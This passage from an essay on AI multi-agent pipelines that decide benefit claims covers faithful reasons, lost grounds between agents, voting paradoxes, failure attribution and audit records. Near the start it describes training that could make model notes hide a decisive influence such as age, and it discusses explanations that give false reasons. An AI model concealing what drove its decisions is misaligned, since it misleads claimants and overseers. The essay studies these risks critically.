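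This was one small run, and an authority that uses a finished model does not train it. But an authority could cause the same problem if it had a supplier adjust the model for the claims it handles. Suppose a reviewer marked down every subagent note that mentioned a claimant's age, and the supplier retrained the model on those marks. The notes might stop mentioning age while the votes still depended on it. It would be safer to test the votes by changing the age on sample claims, and to leave the notes out of the training.

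### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

A refusal letter can give a true reason and still lead the applicant to waste months. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this by having language models explain decisions that a program had already made using fixed rules, so the correct explanation was known exactly.

In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the program would refuse it again because of the home.

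Arunkumar V calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Citing one reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven rule systems, that almost never happened when a refusal had several reasons.

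Three of the systems came from American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four from software that controls access to computer systems. The experiment used 420 invented refusals, half of which had more than one reason, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. On the refusals with several reasons, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Explanations that could lead to a reversal |
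|---|---|
| Leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
| Larger open models | 44–97% |
| Smaller open models | 23–70% |

An authority using one of the best models would therefore avoid most of these failures. But even the commercial models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, and people whose claims fail on many grounds are probably more likely than others to need clear advice.

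Ordinary quality checks missed the problem. Checking whether an explanation gave a true reason was no better than chance at identifying explanations that an applicant could follow and still be refused. AI judges asked whether the reasons were correct gave high marks to 84–89% of the explanations. The strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated good explanations from bad almost perfectly when asked whether acting on them would work, but a weaker judge did much worse.

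The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models that had room to improve. Telling three of the smaller models to explain what the applicant should change did not help. When the researcher applied the changes these models suggested, the program granted the request only 17–21% of the time. When the prompt contained a complete list of the reasons, the same three models' suggestions led to the request being granted 95% of the time on average.

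The study is limited because it simplified the benefit rules and used no human readers. It also relied on another language model to identify the facts that each explanation cited, although a human check of 200 explanations matched that model's verdict in 95% of cases. Because the refusals were invented, they do not show how often real claims fail on several grounds. Some applicants cannot change the relevant facts, such as their citizenship, and need a letter that tells them so. The study did not measure whether models tell them this.

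For Ms Novak, the remedy is fairly simple. If the subagents found that she failed both conditions, the letter should say so. Otherwise she might pay for a new walking assessment, prove she meets condition A, and then lose on condition B. The authority cannot calculate her walking distance from a rule, but it knows she must meet both conditions, so an ordinary program can check that the letter covers every condition she failed.

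### Which failures would matter in law?

No court has ruled on whether a model's explanation is faithful. If the law requires an authority to give its actual grounds, as the Australian and English cases discussed earlier suggest, the failures above would probably have different consequences.

| What is wrong with the letter | Example | Probable legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a ground that played no part | The vote depended on condition B, but the letter discusses only A | The letter is misleading, and the authority could not normally switch to B in court (*Ermakov*) |
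| It omits an improper influence | A caseworker's note saying "probably a refusal" changed the vote | The letter is misleading, and the influence may itself make the decision unlawful |
| It omits a second sufficient ground | She failed A and B, but the letter mentions only A | The letter is true but incomplete, and may be inadequate |
| It omits minor considerations | The subagent also read an old appointment letter | The letter is adequate (*Porter*) |
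| It faithfully reports a mistake | The subagent read 18 metres as 80 | The reasons may be adequate, but the decision is open to challenge on its substance |

The omitted second ground is the hardest to classify. Where an Australian statute requires findings on all material questions of fact, a letter that ignored condition B would probably be inadequate. *Porter* is less clear, because it allows short reasons that cover only the main disputed issues. But Lord Brown also said there that reasons should help a disappointed developer judge the prospects of another application. By analogy, a benefit claimant should be able to tell whether it is worth applying again, and a letter that mentioned only condition A would mislead her.

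Not every cause of a decision is a ground for it. Suppose the subagent preferred the doctor's letter because it came first in the file. The subagent did not treat the order of the documents as a consideration, just as a tired official does not treat tiredness as one. The law has never required a decision letter to list such causes. If the decision letter said only that the authority preferred the doctor's evidence, it would be true, though perhaps too brief to be adequate. If it also explained the preference by saying that the doctor's examination was more recent, when the date had made no difference, it would give a false reason. Asking a model for a fuller explanation can therefore make a decision letter look more adequate while adding false claims.

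### Why an average cannot vouch for one letter

An authority might defend Ms Novak's letter by showing that its model had done well in a faithfulness test. Suppose 95% of the model's explanations in the test were faithful. If the authority sent 10,000 refusals, it should expect about 500 unfaithful letters, and the test would not reveal which ones. A court reviewing her case has to decide whether her letter gives the actual grounds for the refusal.

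An average rate of faithfulness cannot prove why a subagent refused a particular claim. Robodebt rested on a similar mistake, because it treated an average of yearly income as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

The average may not apply to the authority's own work. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that such explanations cannot be trusted in general. Mayne and colleagues later found a gap between diabetes cases and moral dilemmas, which also suggests that faithfulness varies with the type of case. They warn that their score describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

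Tests on Ms Novak's own file would be better evidence. The authority could run the assessment 100 times with the caseworker's note and 100 times without it. If the subagent refused her 90 times with the note and 30 times without it, the note clearly mattered, and a letter that left it out would be hard to defend. If removing the note changed nothing, the authority would have ruled out one hidden influence, but there could be others it had not tested. Such tests are therefore better at exposing a false explanation than at confirming a true one, and like any rerun, they cannot show what happened in the original run.

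Average results still have a legal use. After *Bridges*, a UK authority would struggle to justify using a model without checking how often it makes certain kinds of mistake. Although a good result cannot confirm the reasons given in any single letter, a poor one could show that the authority should not have relied on the model's explanations at all.

### Are human explanations any better?

Defenders of AI-written reasons can fairly reply that people also misreport the causes of their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, almost all of the shoppers denied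 that it had affected them. The experiment was much like a hint test, and the shoppers acknowledged the influence less often than any of the models above.

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

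Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's accounts of their own behaviour were often no more accurate than an observer's guess. Mayne and colleagues found that models did slightly better than an outside observer. The studies measured different things, so their results cannot be used to rank people against models, but they make it hard to argue that reasons are reliable simply because a person wrote them.

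Like the tests on models, the human experiments are weak evidence here because they differ greatly from decisions in a benefits office. Choosing stockings is a matter of taste and has no important consequences. An official who compares two medical letters with a written condition has a rule to follow and often keeps notes, so the official's account of the decision may well be more accurate than a shopper's.

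Courts generally presume that an official's account of their reasons is honest, rather than relying on psychological evidence that it is true. They can test the account when there are grounds for doubt, as in *Pintarich*. A subagent cannot give evidence, but an authority can rerun it under controlled conditions, which is impossible with an official who remembers the case.

A model's habit could also affect more people than an official's. An official who unconsciously favours the first letter in a file affects only their own claimants, and colleagues may decide similar cases differently. If the model behind the pipeline has the same habit, it could affect every claimant with conflicting medical evidence, and each could receive a convincing letter that gives some other reason.

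## What happens to reasons when work passes between agents?

Even if every agent in a pipeline described its own step accurately, the final letter could fail to explain the result, because the grounds for it can be lost between agents. This problem is separate from whether a single model's explanation is faithful. No court has ruled on it, so the legal consequences suggested below are inferences.

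### How a pipeline loses its grounds

A summary can drop the decisive fact, as with the Home Office's asylum tools. If the medical summary omits the physiotherapist's figure of 30 metres, all three assessing subagents can truthfully write that the only measurement they received was 80 metres.

In an experiment reported in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), researchers chose everyday moral disputes that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, then had several agents discuss them. The group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of the disputes. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation, because the single model would probably also have made some mistakes on a second attempt. The groups also tended to reach the judgment that the underlying model already leaned towards. Ms Novak's assessors might likewise drift towards whatever the model usually concludes about claims like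 hers, and no agent would have recorded a finding to that effect.

A later agent can also mistake a guess for a finding. Suppose Ms Novak's surgeon gives no recovery time in his or her letter, and the subagent that extracts the facts writes "recovery likely within a year" because that is usual for the operation. If the assessors receive this line in a list of facts, they may reject condition B because of it, and the drafting subagent may then tell Ms Novak that her doctors expect her to recover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case from a forecasting experiment, in which the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

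The drafting subagent may never receive the assessors' reasons for their votes. If the orchestrator sends it only the file and the result, it has to infer those reasons from them, and it will probably choose the ground that the file supports best, which may not be the ground that decided the vote. Sending it the assessors' notes would be an easy improvement, although the notes may not faithfully reflect how the assessors decided.

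The orchestrator's choice of questions is harder to notice. Ms Novak's doctor and physiotherapist disagree about how far she can walk. A subagent would be correct to answer yes if the orchestrator asked whether there is evidence that she can walk 50 metres, and also if it asked whether there is evidence that she cannot. An assessor who receives only one of these answers may never discover the other. The letter would then report a true answer without disclosing that the wording of the question had decided the claim.

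Agents often fail to recover from a bad starting point like this. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer on questions about medicine, finance, coding and other subjects with 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at about 35%. But the agents persisted with a wrong framing in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, and they failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failures and 37% of the successes.

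The groups used open-weight models, several of them small, so stronger models may recover more often. But Ms Novak's pipeline would give them little chance to do so, because the work moves in one direction and no assessor can send the medical summary back. *DiscernBench* (2026) recommends evaluating how a group of agents passes on, suppresses or weights its intermediate judgments, as well as whether the final answer is right.

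### How much eight handoffs could lose

Suppose each handoff preserves the relevant grounds 95% of the time. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Ms Novak's pipeline has eight handoffs if one counts the three sets of findings that go to the assessors, their three votes, the orchestrator's brief to the drafting subagent and the draft that goes to the official. If the handoffs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eight preserve the grounds is:

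0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

About a third of the letters would lack some of the relevant grounds, even though each handoff worked 19 times out of 20.

Independence means that a loss at one handoff makes a loss at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the share of claims that keep their grounds could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It would be 60% if no claim lost its grounds more than once, because eight separate losses of 5% would affect 40% of claims. It would be 95% if the same 5% of claims lost their grounds at every handoff.

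In practice, losses probably cluster in difficult files. Suppose that four claims out of five have simple files, and each handoff preserves their grounds 99% of the time. In the fifth, the medical evidence is long and contradictory, and each handoff preserves the grounds only 79% of the time. The average is still 95%. About 77% of all claims keep their grounds through all eight handoffs, compared with 66% if every handoff had the average rate, but the figure is 92% for simple claims and only 15% for difficult ones. Ms Novak's claim is difficult because its letters conflict.

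The agents may also share weaknesses. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), shared training, similar prompts and contact between agents can lead many of them to the same wrong answer for similar reasons. Agreement among three assessors that use one model and read one summary is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who examined the file separately.

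The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every loss is permanent. An assessor with access to the original medical letters could recover a figure left out of the summary.

### A refusal that no majority finding supports

Even if every ground survives, combining the assessors' views can leave the refusal without one. Suppose they reach these conclusions:

| | Does she meet A? | Does she meet B? | Vote |
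|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor 1** | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| **Assessor 2** | Yes | No | Refuse |
| **Assessor 3** | No | Yes | Refuse |
| **Majority** | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Refuse (2 to 1) |

Each assessor has applied the law correctly to its own findings, and the vote is 2 to 1 to refuse. But a majority found that she meets condition A and a majority found that she meets condition B, so on those findings she qualifies. If the drafting subagent gives her failure to meet A as the reason for refusal, it adopts a view that two of the three assessors rejected, and the same is true of B. In *Dover*, the council could not show that the majority shared the views in the minutes, whereas here the notes would show that the majority disagreed with the stated reason.

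Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can produce it too. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it is not just a quirk of majority voting. They considered rules that turn the judgments of a group's members into judgments of the group, and set these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of judgments, provided each member's own judgments are consistent.
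- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question using only the members' answers to that question, and treats all questions in the same way.
- The group's judgments answer every question and do not contradict each other.

No rule can satisfy all of these when a group has to judge two separate claims and their combination, as the assessors do with A, B and whether Ms Novak qualifies.

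Her case shows why. Two assessors accept that she meets A, two that she meets B, and two that she does not qualify. If the rule gives the assessors equal weight and treats all questions alike, the result for each claim depends only on how many assessors accept it, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them means holding that she meets both conditions but does not qualify, and rejecting them means holding that she meets neither condition but does qualify, so the group contradicts itself either way.

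*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) explains that, in related theorems, some kinds of logical dependence between claims can force a dictatorship, in which one individual always determines the group's judgment.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Most multi-agent systems decide by majority vote, a judge or consensus, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). A judging agent avoids the paradox by replacing the assessors' judgments with its own, so the letter would have to give the judge's reasons instead of theirs. A consensus rule leaves a question unanswered when the assessors disagree about it. In Ms Novak's case they disagree about both conditions, so the pipeline would reach no decision and could pass the claim to an official with both disagreements marked.

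### Voting on each condition instead

The assessors could also vote separately on A and B, and an ordinary program could then apply the legislation, granting the claim if a majority says yes to each. Ms Novak would win. If she had lost, a majority would have found against her on at least one condition, and the letter could name that condition. This method fits the duty to give reasons well, because the result follows from the group's own findings.

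The method has costs. The authority would pay a claim that two of its three assessors thought it should refuse. It would also make a different mix of mistakes. Suppose each assessor is right about each condition 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The group would then reach the correct result this often:

| The truth about the claimant | Vote on the outcome | Vote on each condition |
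|---|---|---|
| **She meets both conditions** | 70% | 80% |
| **She fails one condition** | 93% | 91% |
| **She fails both conditions** | 99.5% | 98.9% |

Voting on each condition would approve more genuine claims but also slightly more invalid ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a disability benefit, but it is a policy choice, and someone with the authority to make it should do so knowingly.

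The result can also depend on how the orchestrator divides the question. Suppose she meets condition B only if her injury will last 12 months without treatment and will last that long even with surgery. Assessor 1 accepts both points, assessor 2 only the first and assessor 3 only the second. She fails B by 2 to 1 if they vote on it as a whole, but meets it if they vote on each point separately, because each point passes by 2 to 1. The orchestrator could therefore reverse the result by splitting the question, without any assessor changing its answers. It would be safer for the authority to fix the questions in advance and follow the wording of the legislation.

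Some decisions do not divide neatly into separate questions. If the legislation let the authority pay in "exceptional circumstances", the assessors might have to consider Ms Novak's pain, isolation and lack of transport together to agree that her circumstances were exceptional. If they voted on each factor separately, they could miss that agreement.

### Which agent caused the result?

When a letter does not explain a result, the authority may want to know which agent was responsible. The nearest research is the MAST study by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025), which examined why multi-agent systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They also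 argued that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable.

These labels describe what went wrong in a run but do not prove what caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that the MAST study also found checking failures in many successful runs. The MAST study's stronger causal evidence comes from changing the design of whole systems, which produced gains of 9.4% and 15.6%.

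Other researchers try to identify the agent and step at fault in a particular run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems answering real-world research questions. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The work took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

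The researchers then gave the logs to language models. The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have scored about 21% and 12%. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero for the longest logs.

These scores were low partly because the Who&When logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this made at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records and found that including the agents' inputs and details of the system raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from about 17% to 30%. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) also notes that attribution is difficult when a log preserves the messages but not how information flowed between agents.

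Newer methods do better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace which agents used which information, follow errors through those connections and use a model to identify which correction would have prevented the failure. *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest scores of this group, using a model trained for the task and tested on a different set of failures.

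| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues**, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| **Chen and colleagues**, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| **Liao and colleagues**, Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| **Liao and colleagues**, Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| ***ASCon***, different dataset | 81.6% | 63.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the failures differ and Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task. A high score can also be misleading. A later benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that for two of the benchmark's systems, a simple program could identify 95–100% of the faulty steps from each step's reasoning alone, without comparing the step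 with the rest of the run. The program was therefore recognising the style of inserted errors, not checking for mistakes. The pipeline's real mistakes in Ms Novak's case might not have that style.

Even a perfect method would not give her reasons. These benchmarks start from a known failure, but nobody has established that it was wrong to refuse her, and the authority may owe her reasons even if it was right. There may also be no single agent to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible explanations, depending on how one thinks the task should have been done. If the summariser drops the physiotherapist's figure and the assessors never check whether other measurements exist, it is reasonable to blame either.

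Attribution is more useful for improving a pipeline than for explaining a letter. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were often wrong about individual runs but correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An authority could use such methods to learn that its medical summariser needed attention.

### Replaying part of the run

An authority can test a suspected influence by rerunning a subagent with and without it, as in the earlier example of the caseworker's note. Counterfactual replay applies the same idea to part of a pipeline. It could show whether the missing physiotherapist's figure affected Ms Novak's result:

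1. Restore the pipeline to its state just before the assessors received the medical summary.
2. Add the figure of 30 metres to the summary and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agents redo all the later steps, many times.
4. Repeat the process with the original summary and compare the results.

The runs with the original summary are necessary because agents sometimes reach a different result simply by trying again.

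*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this kind of comparison to test how well models diagnose failures. A single agent did simulated office work for an online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries, and another model chose one of its actions to replace. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action did. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The researchers caution that an action whose replacement fixes a failure did not necessarily cause it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, adding replay to complete records improved accuracy on steps only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

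Variation between runs limits what replay can prove. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that models hosted by a supplier can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Rerunning one step also makes the agents take every later decision again. An irrelevant early step, such as checking Ms Novak's address, could therefore seem to matter because the assessors happened to vote differently afterwards. To address this, Shah looks for the latest step at which deciding again still clearly affects the outcome. This identifies when the result became fixed, which helps to locate a cause but does not explain the decision taken at that step.

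The restored pipeline may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored each several times. The restored copies always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in a sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. An authority should therefore compare replays with the original run, not only with each other. The experiment used no language model and the final outcome never changed, so it does not show how often a replay of Ms Novak's claim would mislead. As a different precaution, Canale and Soulis discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because their outcomes were not stable enough on restart.

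Voting also makes it difficult to measure each assessor's influence. If all three assessors vote to refuse Ms Novak, changing any one vote still leaves a majority against her, so testing one assessor at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. *HANSARD* (2026) identifies this problem in systems with redundant agents and proposes measuring the effect of removing agents together as well as separately. If the vote is instead 2 to 1 against her, changing either vote to refuse would reverse the result, so each of those two assessors would appear wholly responsible.

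Shah handles joint causes with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations of steps. In an artificial test where two steps had to go wrong together, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect. The same method would divide responsibility for a 2 to 1 refusal equally between the two assessors who voted for it. That may be fair, but to answer a refusal letter, Ms Novak needs to know what assessor 2 found, not only that it was half responsible.

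### Why dividing the work can still help

An authority could avoid most of these losses by giving the whole claim to one model, but the resulting judgment might be harder to check. An official can quickly confirm that a doctor's letter gives a figure of 80 metres, whereas confirming that Ms Novak "is not entitled" means assessing the claim again. Dividing the work also helped in the Colorado system for unemployment claims, where three agents with separate jobs noticed missing facts more often than one agent that did all three.

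A second agent may also be better at catching a mistake than the agent that made it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp presented models with identical wrong claims in mathematics and logic, either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected the claims more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A handoff can therefore be an opportunity to correct a mistake, provided the receiving agent can check what it receives.

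*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes going further by dividing tasks into parts and having several agents reach a consensus on each. This should catch occasional slips but is much less effective when the agents share a weakness. Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups lost correct minority answers more often. Letting the agents search for evidence reduced failures far more, from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts. By analogy, giving Ms Novak's assessors the original medical letters would probably help her more than adding four assessors.

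Some authors recommend multi-agent systems for public decisions because they expect these systems to be easier to explain. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, argue against leaving decisions about regulations, such as limits on pollution, to a single model, partly because the model's stated reasons might be constructed after the fact.

They propose a separate agent for each group with a stake in the regulation. Each agent would model its group's preferences, and a published method would combine those preferences into a recommendation. Their example is deciding where to build several polluting power plants. A simple majority vote would put them all in one neighbourhood, because most people live elsewhere. Giving more weight to those who would suffer most might spread the plants out. Choosing between these methods means choosing between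 values, and the system would make that choice explicit. A human regulator could reject the recommendation but might have to explain why.

This would make the final step much easier to understand, but the paper's claim that there would be "no mystery" about how the system reached its recommendation is too optimistic. Each agent would still have to work out what its group wanted, and how it did so could be as opaque as the single model's decision. The paper partly addresses this by proposing that people could check whether the system had properly considered their preferences. Nobody has built such a system for regulation, so the claim remains untested.

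*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) suggests a more modest use, in which agents would examine official decisions after publication. One would check that a decision was compatible with existing law, another would estimate its effect on the budget, and they would debate its weaknesses. This is also only a proposal, but because the agents would criticise decisions instead of making them, a reason lost between agents would weaken the criticism without changing anyone's entitlement.

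Ms Novak's claim differs from a regulation because how far she can walk is a question of fact, with no competing preferences to balance. The useful part of the proposal by Hofweber and colleagues is the explicit rule for combining the agents' outputs. The legislation already provides such a rule for the benefit she is claiming, which is payable if A and B are both met. The conflict between her doctor and her physiotherapist remains, but it is a narrow question that an official with both letters could examine.

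## Can an audit trail supply the reasons?

Automated systems might solve the problem of lost grounds by recording everything they do. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, counted this among the benefits of automating government decisions. Designers can program a system to leave "a good audit trail", which could help an authority give reasons and help a reviewer see how the authority used its power. This is an advantage over human officials, who leave no record of most of what they considered. Ms Novak's pipeline could save every document it opened, every prompt and every vote.

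Sales added the condition that the systems must be properly constructed, and described opacity as the reverse of the audit trail. In the lecture, he drew on three kinds of opacity identified by the scholar Jenna Burrell. Developers may conceal how a system works to protect their intellectual property, most people lack the skills to understand it, and some models are too complex even for the people who built them. All three can limit what Ms Novak could learn from a log. The supplier might withhold part of it, she could not read it without help, and even a complete log of the text passed between agents would not show what happened inside each model.

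None of the rulings discussed so far decided whether a log can serve as a statement of reasons, so the conclusions below about Ms Novak's case are inferences.

### What a log shows and what it leaves out

A statement of reasons has to identify the rule, the findings, the evidence and the link between them. A log lists events, and each event leaves something out:

| Event in the log | What it shows | What the reasons still need |
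|---|---|---|
| The medical subagent opened two letters | It had access to both | Which walking distance the authority accepted |
| The policy subagent returned a passage about walking distance | The passage was available | How the authority applied it to her |
| The orchestrator sent the medical summary to assessor 2 | What assessor 2 received | Whether the summary was accurate |
| Assessor 2 returned "refuse" | How it voted | Which condition she failed, and why |

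The link between a reason and the decision is usually the hardest thing to find in an audit trail. If assessor 2 also wrote a note preferring the doctor's letter, the log would prove that it wrote the note, and when, but not that the note determined the vote.

A log can also accurately record the steps of a system that has misunderstood a document. Sales describes *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), in which a taxpayer entered a loss in a free-text space on a tax return instead of the box the tax authority expected. The authority argued that one part of the return was inaccurate when read by itself, as its computer would read it. The UK Supreme Court replied that the meaning of a document in English does not change because a computer reads it. A log of that computer's work could have recorded every box correctly without showing that the taxpayer's note changed what the boxes meant.

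Many real logs contain less than this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools often omit or poorly record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Suppose assessor 2 voted to grant Ms Novak's claim, the run crashed, and assessor 2 voted to refuse it on the retry. A log of completed steps would contain only the second vote.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field and no log entry contains that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, the authority might require every assessor to see all the medical evidence. If its log recorded the assessors' votes but not what they had read, nobody could tell from it whether they had seen all the evidence.

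### Reviewability and decision provenance

In 2021, Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh developed an approach called reviewability for deciding which records to keep. According to *Record Sufficiency*, they divide automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and ask what records a reviewer would need from each. The information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it.

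For Ms Novak's pipeline, the commissioning records would include the contract with the model's supplier and the tests that the authority ran before buying. These records might show that the authority knew the pipeline's medical summaries often left out measurements, though they would not explain why it refused her. Reviewability therefore suits a court that wants to examine the whole system as well as one letter.

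Decision provenance is a related technique for tracing data as it moves through connected systems. It could follow the figure of 80 metres from the doctor's letter through the summary and the assessors' notes to the refusal letter. It could also show that the physiotherapist's figure of 30 metres reached the subagent that summarised the letters but went no further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) extends this idea to agents and calls it "decision–action lineage". The lineage is a chain from the source data to the effects of an action, with one entry for every handoff.

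Tracking provenance is probably the best remedy for evidence that disappears between agents. But it doesn't show how much weight the evidence was given. If both figures had reached the assessors, their paths through the pipeline would look the same, and the authority would still have to explain why it believed the doctor.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Cobbe, Lee and Singh left the format of individual records to future work. *Record Sufficiency*, a November 2026 paper by the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes, proposes one. It deals with claims that were in doubt until a person, body or rule settled them, such as whether a company may publish an image. Organisations usually keep the inputs and result of such a decision, but often not the step between them.

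Brandes calls a record of that step sufficient if it is true and if it lets a reader do four things: explain the result, see what others may rely on it for, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. The reader should need only the record and the items it cites. Ten questions follow from these uses:

1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the answer not already settled?
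3. On what material did the decision rest?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how did the decision-maker apply it?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What must stay true for the result to hold?
9. Can someone derive the result again, and which parts can they not repeat?
10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

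Each question matters because the reader needs its answer to do something. Without an answer to the last one, Ms Novak might understand why she was refused and still not know where to send an objection.

Several of the questions overlap with what the law already requires. Section 25D of Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, for example, covers the evidence and findings. The seventh goes further than most duties to give reasons and would be useful in a benefits system. If Ms Novak's refusal rested only on her walking distance, another office might wrongly read it as a finding that she had recovered from her injury.

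Brandes then separates four properties of a record. Conformance means that the required entries are present, filled in and consistent with each other, which a program can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record accurately shows which evidence was considered and which rule was applied. Establishing this requires information from outside the record. The merits concern whether the decision was right.

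A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it documents can still be wrong. In that case, the record can help someone find the mistake.

The distinctions fit the law of reasons quite well, although Brandes does not claim that a sufficient record would satisfy any legal duty. Adequacy resembles the *Porter* standard, fidelity corresponds to giving the actual grounds, and the merits mostly belong in an appeal rather than in judicial review. So a program that checks conformance does not yet address any of the questions a court would ask.

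### What automatic checks miss

Brandes tested this on a template that he or she had written earlier in JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which fields a data file must contain. The test used three invented records, about a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes made 164 altered copies with one defect each and checked them against the template:

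| Defect | Copies | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A required top-level property was missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions was blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field specific to that type of decision was missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two entries did not fit together, such as a rule citing unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

The template missed 113 of the defects. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so these figures don't show how many mistakes such checks would catch in real records.

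Individual examples are stronger evidence here, because one is enough to show a limit. Five sample records that came with the template passed every check, yet all five had identical text on how to challenge the decision. Someone disputing a label would have received the same generic instructions as someone disputing the approval of a piece of software. An authority's pipeline could likewise repeat a sentence like "We considered all the evidence" thousands of times a day and still pass the checks.

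In the most important example, Brandes falsified the record about the dataset label to show that everyone had agreed. In fact, two people had voted for the label and one against, and a model's output had matched the minority vote. The false record passed all the checks and would have convinced a reader. Only a comparison with the voting platform's own log would have exposed it. Similarly, a 2 to 1 vote against Ms Novak could be recorded as unanimous, and neither a program nor a judge could detect the change from that record alone.

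In another example, the record was true but showed that the decision-maker had misapplied a rule. The rule covered changes made to a trial after enrolment had begun, and the decision-maker had applied it to an earlier change. General checks missed the error, but a reader could find it by comparing the dates. A record of Ms Novak's refusal would be similarly useful if it truthfully stated that she could walk 40 metres and therefore failed the 50-metre condition.

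### Reasons produced by the billion

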